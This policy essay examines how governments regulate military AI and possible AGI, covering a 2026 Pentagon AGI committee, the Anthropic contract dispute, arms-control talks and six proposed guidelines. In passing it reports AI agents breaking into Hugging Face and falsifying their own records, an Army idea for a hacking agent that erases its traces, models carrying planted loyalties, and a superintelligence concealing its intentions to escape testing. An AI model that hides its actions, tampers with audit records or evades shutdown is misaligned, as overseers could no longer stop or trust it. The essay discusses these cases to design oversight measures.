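In December 2025 Congress ordered a Pentagon steering committee to make policy for AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (section 1535 of the 2026 defence act). This is the clearest official attempt so far to set ethical rules for the technology before it exists.

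*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) sets out the committee's duties. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study whether rivals are pursuing it, and assess how AGI would affect commanders. Its strategy must include measurable goals, an assessment of whether people could override the AI, and "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that keep appropriate human decisions in the system and prevent misuse.

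The law leaves the hardest questions to the committee. It does not define AGI, and it requires the guardrails to preserve human decisions only "to the extent practical". A commander who thought human approval was too slow could call it impractical. Still, most of these duties concern effects, such as whether a person can override the system, so the committee can start on them without knowing how AGI will work.

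The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by 30 June, and none seems to have appeared since. The law does not require an announcement, so the committee may be meeting privately. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on its plans. The law gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and its members already have some of the busiest jobs in the armed forces. Basumallik and colleagues fear that the members will pass the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later.

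Even if the committee started on time, its quarterly schedule would allow only three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee then has no further deadline in the eleven months before it expires at the end of 2027. It could use that time to turn its findings into orders, but Congress would probably have to keep asking it to.

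A neighbouring provision, Section 1533, requires a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The method must be ready by June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. A major system is one that has at least 500 users a year and is past research and testing. This limit is sensible if the danger grows with the number of users, but general AI may be dangerous while it is still being tested or has few users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and the Pentagon might give its most powerful model to fewer than 500 people because it is so powerful.

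AGI is much less prominent in the drafts of the 2027 act, as Basumallik and colleagues describe them. They list provisions on autonomous weapons, buying AI, reporting AI incidents and rival states' AI, but no successor to the AGI committee. That may be reasonable, since the committee has not yet reported, but it means that most official planning for AGI depends on the 2026 provision, which expires in a year.

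### When a supplier writes the rule

The sharpest dispute over military AI in 2026 concerned Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which did not allow the use of the company's models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Hegseth's January order required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions.

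The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country, and that a commander in the middle of an operation can't stop to ask a supplier whether an action fits its terms. Officials also said they did not want to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, and that the law already restricted them. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough for weapons without human oversight. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

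In late February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Arms Control Today calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented against a prominent American technology firm. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned the government's treatment of the company, so they did not settle whether a supplier's ethical limits should bind an army.

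OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head. It accepted all lawful uses, with limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy, including Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to those standards as they stood at signing, even if the government later relaxed them. That matters because the president ordered a rewrite of the directive about three months later.

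The Pentagon is right that voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a future supplier might insist on worse terms than Anthropic's. But the Pentagon can waive its own directive, while changing a contract requires the supplier's agreement. Still, a contract restricts the Pentagon only as long as it needs that supplier. NSPM-11 also ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models from several companies faster. Any single company's conditions will matter less as its models become easier to replace.

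The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September does not fill this gap. It is voluntary, and it deals more with the companies' internal controls and outside auditors than with how armies use their products.

### What governments have promised one another

The United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test AI systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. An early version included a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text left it out. The promises closely resemble the Pentagon's own policies of the time,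 so the United States had to change little to meet them.

Allies and rivals have used different words for the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of them.

| Who | Preferred wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09, 2023 |
| Britain | "Appropriate human oversight" | Defence ministry rules on AI, 2024 |
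| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Principles of 2021, revised in 2024 |
| 42 states | "Meaningful human control" | Joint statement in Geneva, 2025 |

For some countries, the difference is smaller than it looks. Britain also uses the term "meaningful human control" in its wider doctrine, and expects to achieve it through whatever human involvement suits the context. The wording can still matter in a particular case. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank it finds. An American reviewer might accept this if the officer knew the area and had tested the drone. Someone who wanted meaningful human control could object that the officer would not know where or when the drone would strike, and that a bus full of civilians might arrive in the fifth hour.

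Negotiators discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which governments added a ban on blinding lasers. A review conference in November 2026 extended the talks by two years but left open whether they should lead to a legally binding rule. Participants decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement.

Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that a new treaty would be premature. The United States has also resisted a treaty. Its officials have argued that the law does not require human control as such, and that a more precise autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians than a tired soldier. In late 2025, both countries voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported.

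The Red Cross answers that humanitarian law requires judgments about particular attacks. An attacker must decide whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and can't do so without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit and when. Since 2021 the organisation has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, and on those that target people. It wants limits on the targets, area and duration of use for other autonomous weapons. In the drone example, an officer might comply by limiting the search to five square kilometres of empty desert for twenty minutes.

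The American argument about precision is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but it does not address this point, because a weapon can select the wrong target and hit it precisely. The Red Cross's limits would also allow most of the defensive systems that navies rely on.

The United States can change its mind in this forum, as it did on the laser protocol within nine months in 1995. But the US Army soon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser, whereas it is now reorganising around autonomous weapons. Two more years of talks will therefore give armed forces more time to become dependent on these weapons, which makes a strong treaty harder to reach.

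### Which rules changed what anyone did?

Directive 3000.09 has probably influenced how the Pentagon designs and tests weapons, because it requires a review in which engineers show senior officials how a commander would control the system. The review may also discourage teams from proposing weapons they expect to fail it. But nobody outside the Pentagon can compare a weapon before and after the review, and the armed forces would test expensive weapons anyway. Hegseth's willingness to loosen rules suggests that he thinks they burden the Pentagon, but it does not show that this rule has made any weapon safer.

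The ethical principles have changed the Pentagon more clearly than its products. By April 2026 it had finished 35 of the 64 tasks, and its main branches had appointed people to lead the work. GAO's survey found that most projects had at least started to follow the tenets, but that little happens when a project departs from them.

Anthropic's contract is the best evidence that a rule restricted someone, because the Pentagon went to such lengths to remove its restrictions. But if officials truly had no plans to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the restrictions changed no operation, and the dispute was about who decides how the military uses Claude. The dispute did change the conduct of Anthropic, which gave up government business to keep its terms. It may also have shown other suppliers that they could lose government business over such terms.

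There is little sign that the international rules have changed any army's plans. Section 1535 has produced nothing that outsiders can examine, but the report it requires is not due yet.

The duty to report has had the most visible results, perhaps because it is the least demanding. GAO looked into Responsible AI because a Senate committee told it to, and the public learned about the empty posts and that some officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. Deadlines alone have done less. The firm deadlines for the steering committee and the new version of Directive 3000.09 both passed without any public result. An auditor can ask officials why, but most other people have to wait for a document that the Pentagon may never publish. The annual reports to Congress on autonomous weapons could eventually show whether the directive works. One documented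 case in which reviewers refused a weapon, or sent it back for changes, would be better evidence than anything now public.

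## Which guidelines for general AI could be set now?

Governments wrote most of today's rules for military AI with particular weapons in mind. Nobody has built general AI yet, so it is safer to base guidelines for it on moral premises that hold however the machine works. Two of these premises come from just-war thinking, the long tradition of argument about when and how people may fight. They are discrimination, the duty to spare civilians, and proportionality, the duty to limit harm. Humanitarian law also imposes both duties. Two more premises are that somebody must answer for every killing and that armed force belongs under lawful civilian authority.

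These duties apply before a war begins. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that a state must justify the particular way it prepares to fight. It cites the philosopher Harry van der Linden, who thinks states should prepare in ways that make both unjust wars and unjust conduct in war less likely. On this view, an army does wrong by buying a weapon it could never aim lawfully, even before using it.

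Six guidelines follow fairly directly from these premises. They mostly describe effects rather than mechanisms, but enforcing some of them would require new science.

### Only people decide on nuclear use

One guideline that could be set now would forbid giving a machine the ability to launch a nuclear weapon without a person's order. It assumes almost nothing about future AI, because it is based on the principle that someone who understands what a nuclear attack means should make the decision and be held responsible for it.

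In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no inspections. A year later, well over 100 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, both in committee and in full session. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution covered much more than the launch decision, so a government could oppose it and still intend to leave that decision to people.

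In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers more than nuclear weapons but commits them to less, because an officer who merely types a request is "involved", and nobody has defined "major". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to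 comply.

A president who has six minutes to decide and only one screen of AI-written analysis to go on does not really control the decision. The guideline should therefore also require a source of warning independent of the AI system and enough time to consult it.

An automatic launcher would add little to what people can already do, and it would remove the chance for someone to question a false alarm, as Petrov did. The argument for one is that an enemy might kill a country's leaders before they could retaliate, so they could wait during an alarm only if they knew the country would strike back without them. People can provide that assurance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, but by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

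Rivals cannot inspect each other's launch software, but a state would gain little by cheating. A secret automatic launcher doesn't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and announcing it would mean admitting the breach.

### A person answers for each use of force

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say they warned the army that the machine might choose badly, and the commanding officer can say she never ordered the attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

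One reply, from Marcus Schulzke in 2013, is that armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command, so commanders and developers can each answer for their own part. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared weapons with bridges in 2016. No bridge is perfectly safe, and if one collapses despite meeting its safety standard, perhaps nobody is to blame, as long as the people who set the standard chose a fair level of risk. This answer works well for rare failures of a well-tested weapon, but less well for a machine so new that nobody can say how often it fails.

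Sparrow also considered holding the commander responsible for whatever the machine does, but thought this unfair if the machine really makes its own choices. It seems fair, however, if she knows the risk and can refuse to take it. Under the guideline, a named officer must know before a mission what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and roughly how often it makes mistakes, and must accept responsibility for using it. If no officer could honestly accept, the army may not use the weapon. The rule becomes stricter as machines become less predictable, without anyone having to rewrite it.

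Testers can already measure error rates for weapons with narrow tasks. Measuring them for AGI would be much harder, because it could respond to a new situation in ways no test had covered. For now, a guideline would probably keep AGI out of decisions to attack, except on missions with very tight limits.

Soldiers may worry that the named officer will become a scapegoat, with a lieutenant taking the blame for software that a general approved. To prevent this, the record should also name the people who approved the weapon and those who tested it. An enemy can't check who signed for an attack, though a court might later. Even so, an army owes it to civilians to follow the guideline whatever the other side does.

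### Military AI obeys lawful authority

An AI-enabled coup would need machines that obey one person. This guideline forbids armed forces to use AI that has a hidden loyalty or is told to follow a leader even when the leader breaks the law. It also requires military AI to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, which are orders that any reasonable soldier would recognize as illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

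At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, Representative John McGuire of Virginia worried that AI could stop American forces from taking lethal action because a model had reached its own conclusion about "moral" behaviour, AP reported. This is a reasonable fear, since an elected government should not lose a lawful battle because a company's model refuses to take part. But the guideline would not allow such a refusal. It lets a machine refuse only what a soldier would have to refuse, and a model that blocked a lawful strike would be disobeying lawful authority.

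Mistaken refusals are the harder problem. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 orders are manifestly unlawful, and a model refuses 99% of those but also 0.1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 110 orders, of which about 100 would be lawful. A commander would soon learn to ignore its refusals, including the ten or so that were correct.

Until models do much better than this, an order that a model refuses should go to a second officer instead of being cancelled. This officer should be outside the immediate command of whoever gave the order, or a coup plotter could appoint an ally. There is no time for this review when a ship is defending itself against missiles, but few orders to shoot down a missile are manifestly unlawful.

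Writing the ban on personal loyalty requires no new science, but enforcing it depends on audits that may not work on AGI.

A rival state could not verify any of this, and the two sides might define lawful authority differently. China's army, for example, serves the Communist Party. The guideline therefore makes more sense as domestic law, with legislators and courts checking the auditors' work.

### Armed forces field nothing they cannot stop and audit

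Discrimination and proportionality both require that someone can call off an attack if a school bus appears. The guideline forbids armed forces to field a system if it could do harm before anyone could stop it, or if investigators could not reconstruct what it did. The Army's documents on hacking agents propose an agent that deletes its own traces, which would violate the guideline.

A machine can stop on its own as well as on command. This matters because military engineers may object that an enemy could steal a stop command, and that a drone under the sea or under heavy jamming would never receive it. In 1907, governments at The Hague agreed that floating mines must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. Navies did not always obey, but the rule shows that a weapon can have a time limit without a radio link. A drone that switches itself off may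 lose a battle it could have won, and the guideline accepts that risk.

Timing a shutdown is fairly simple. Auditing takes more care because an AI agent may falsify its own records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack. The records should therefore go to a separate computer that the AI system cannot alter. Neither measure helps much against a superintelligence that hides its intentions until it has left the test site. Under the guideline, anyone who wants to field such a machine must first show that people could stop it.

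Rivals would find it hard to verify each other's compliance with such guidelines, which is a serious weakness. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The missiles looked identical from the outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. No equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

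Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. Two armies could, for instance, invite each other to watch shutdown tests. A test would show that the host had built a way to stop the system and practised using it, though seeing one copy stop on one day would fall well short of proving that the system could always be stopped.

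### Rivals tell each other of incidents

If an AI agent escapes and attacks another country's hospital, that country may think it is at war. A guideline set now could require governments to disclose such an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

The United States and China have made a start. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits on 25 September 2026. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

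Progress since then has been mostly verbal. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump returned from Shenzhen announcing "joint guardrails", a real change of tone for him, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would begin. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open.

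Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe what the planned channel still needs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

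The lower threshold could produce many alerts, and officials who receive too many may stop reading them. It still seems to have an advantage, because the damage may not be clear for days.

The guideline needs little science, but it depends on companies detecting attacks by their own agents. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, even with a good hotline the White House would have had nothing to report until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

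A government could also use the channel to lie, by calling a deliberate attack an accident. An alert is still useful if it is more likely after an accident than after an attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that the victim of an intrusion thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. The other side sends a prompt and detailed alert after 80% of its accidents, and fakes one after 20% of its attacks. The chance of a deliberate attack is then 20% if an alert arrives and 80% if it doesn't. If faking becomes so easy that alerts also follow 80% of attacks, the chance is 50% whether or not an alert arrives.

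An alert should therefore contain something that an attacker would not want to give away, such as a way to find and shut down the agents. Including such information also makes governments reluctant to send alerts. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. A rival can verify only the incidents that reach its own networks, because it cannot distinguish a country that hides its accidents from one that has none.

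Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US and China can agree on. If so, this guideline is a sensible priority, because both governments benefit from it even if they trust each other on nothing else. A credible message from Beijing might also have helped the players in RAND's exercise who suspected China was behind an attack by rogue AI agents.

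### No state uses AGI to seek domination

Just-war thinking allows a state to fight in self-defence but not to subjugate its neighbours. The last guideline applies this principle to AGI by forbidding a state that gains a large lead from using it to threaten other states' survival or independence. It would still allow better defences, faster logistics and ordinary competition.

A promise of this kind could prevent a war, but only if the rival believes that the builder will still keep it after AGI arrives. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could make the promise believable on its own. They divide the difficulty in two:

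- Power shift: a cost that would deter a government from breaking its word today may look trivial once AGI has made it vastly richer and stronger.
- Type shift: the people who made the promise may leave office, or may change their minds when domination becomes possible.

A public pledge not to use AGI to attack other countries has two weaknesses. Breaking a promise usually damages a leader's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. An aggressive government could also make the same pledge, wait until it had AGI and then attack.

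Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals' independence even if it wanted to. They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave, changing who may use the most powerful systems and how, and building chips that would prevent certain capabilities. They regard some further ideas as speculative because the technology for them does not exist yet.

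They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will get these powers. But real governments are less certain, and a little reassurance may then be enough. Let a rival's fear of being overwhelmed be the product of three probabilities:

fear = (AGI can give a decisive advantage) × (the United States will get it) × (the United States would use it this way)

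Suppose the rival puts these three probabilities at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Its fear is their product, 0.15, and it would risk a preventive war if that number were above 0.1. If American restraint lowers the last probability to 0.3, the fear falls to 0.09 and the rival waits. If the rival were certain of the first two, restraint would have to lower the last one below 0.1, which is far harder.

The usual objection is that a state can't safely hold back alone. *Global, selective, or both?* cites a US commission on AI which argued that the country could not give up autonomous weapons while its enemies kept theirs. But the United States could practice restraint in this sense and still keep every weapon that doesn't threaten its rivals' survival. Restraint also serves American interests, because a preventive war would badly hurt even the winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes shaped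 its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

Companies are building the technology, which further complicates setting guidelines. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at Go as a sign of American state power. A government promise that doesn't cover the companies may therefore reassure nobody, even if the government has no control over them.

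Rivals can't verify each other's intentions, and they may disagree about what counts as domination. A missile shield that its owner considers defensive might look threatening to everyone else. The moral rule is clear enough today, but a guarantee that a rival could rely on needs technology that is still largely theoretical.

### Could a treaty or a chip make the promises hold?

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) propose a universal peace treaty to deal with war itself. They distinguish two dangers, a state that uses superintelligence to conquer the world and a superintelligence that goes to war for its own ends, and argue that both are worse while war is still normal. The treaty would not need a definition of AGI, which is an advantage because nobody agrees on one.

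A peace treaty would have to go beyond the UN Charter, which already requires states to refrain from the threat or use of force. In 1928 most of the world's powers renounced war as an instrument of policy, and many of them were fighting one another little more than a decade later. A new treaty might still strengthen the habit of not conquering one's neighbours. But it would not give a frightened government a new way to find out what its rival is building, and a superintelligence acting for itself would not be a party to it.

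By contrast, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a limit that inspectors can measure, a cap on the computing power behind advanced AI. It also proposes emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and an agency to enforce the treaty. Any cap would have to fall over time because training methods keep improving. It would also restrict civilian companies, which the six guidelines mostly leave alone.

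Special chips could make a cap, or a more precise rule, easier to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second, guarded processor that could provide verifiable information about what the chip has done and limit what it does next. The paper discusses using these chips to verify military systems and to support guarantees of sovereignty. Such guarantees are close to what a credible promise not to dominate would require.

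Each side would suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design. They could vet an existing design or develop a new one together and justify every choice. If they trust each other too little for that, each could build its own guard processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might be tolerable, for instance if security rose from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. Both sides would still need a sealed case they trusted, and the physics of tamper-proof cases is less settled than the mathematics of codes.

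Inspectors would also have to catch altered chips. One of the proposed checks is to test one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If someone has altered n chips, then:

chance that the sample includes at least one = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 altered chips and more than 99% for 5,000, but only about 1% for ten. The check is therefore good at exposing a large secret project, which needs many chips, but poor at stopping theft, since copying a powerful model out of the system might take only one compromised device. Other checks, such as cameras in factories and a register of data centres, would have to help prevent theft.

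Nobody has built such a system on an international scale. It couldn't account for chips made before it began, so states would have to register or retire their existing stocks. It also wouldn't show whether a person had really thought before approving an attack. Even so, it is the most promising answer to the problem that undermines the last guideline, because it would let a state prove a claim about its AI without handing over the model.

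### Which guidelines can states adopt first?

Three of the six guidelines could be set now. A fourth needs a revision date, and a fifth needs one for half of its content. The sixth, the promise not to dominate, has to wait.

| Guideline | When to adopt it | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Only people decide on nuclear use | Now | Warning times so short that a human decision becomes a formality |
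| A person answers for each use of force | Now | Investigations showing that officers sign for missions they do not understand |
| Rivals tell each other of incidents | Now, with a provisional threshold | A serious incident that fell below the threshold, or too many trivial alerts |
| Armed forces field nothing they cannot stop and audit | Now, with a revision date | A model that behaves better in tests than in use |
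| Military AI obeys lawful authority | The ban on personal loyalty now, with a revision date; a machine's power to block an order only after testing | Audits that miss a loyalty planted on purpose, or better measurements of wrongful refusals |
| No state uses AGI to seek domination | A pledge is possible now, but a guarantee must wait | Chips or other checks that both sides trust |

Guidelines with a revision date should stay in force until states agree on a new text, so that no government can end a rule by refusing to negotiate. Two years might be a reasonable interval between revisions, given how quickly the models change, and independent testers should be able to call an earlier review after an accident.

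Governments should act on the promise not to dominate while they wait for the science. They can pay for research on trustworthy chips and avoid interfering with rivals' submarines and launchers. They can also stay away from boasting about dominance, which requires no funding and removes one reason for a rival to strike first.

Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could set the threshold for incident alerts there and name the people who will answer them, since neither step requires a shared definition of superintelligence.
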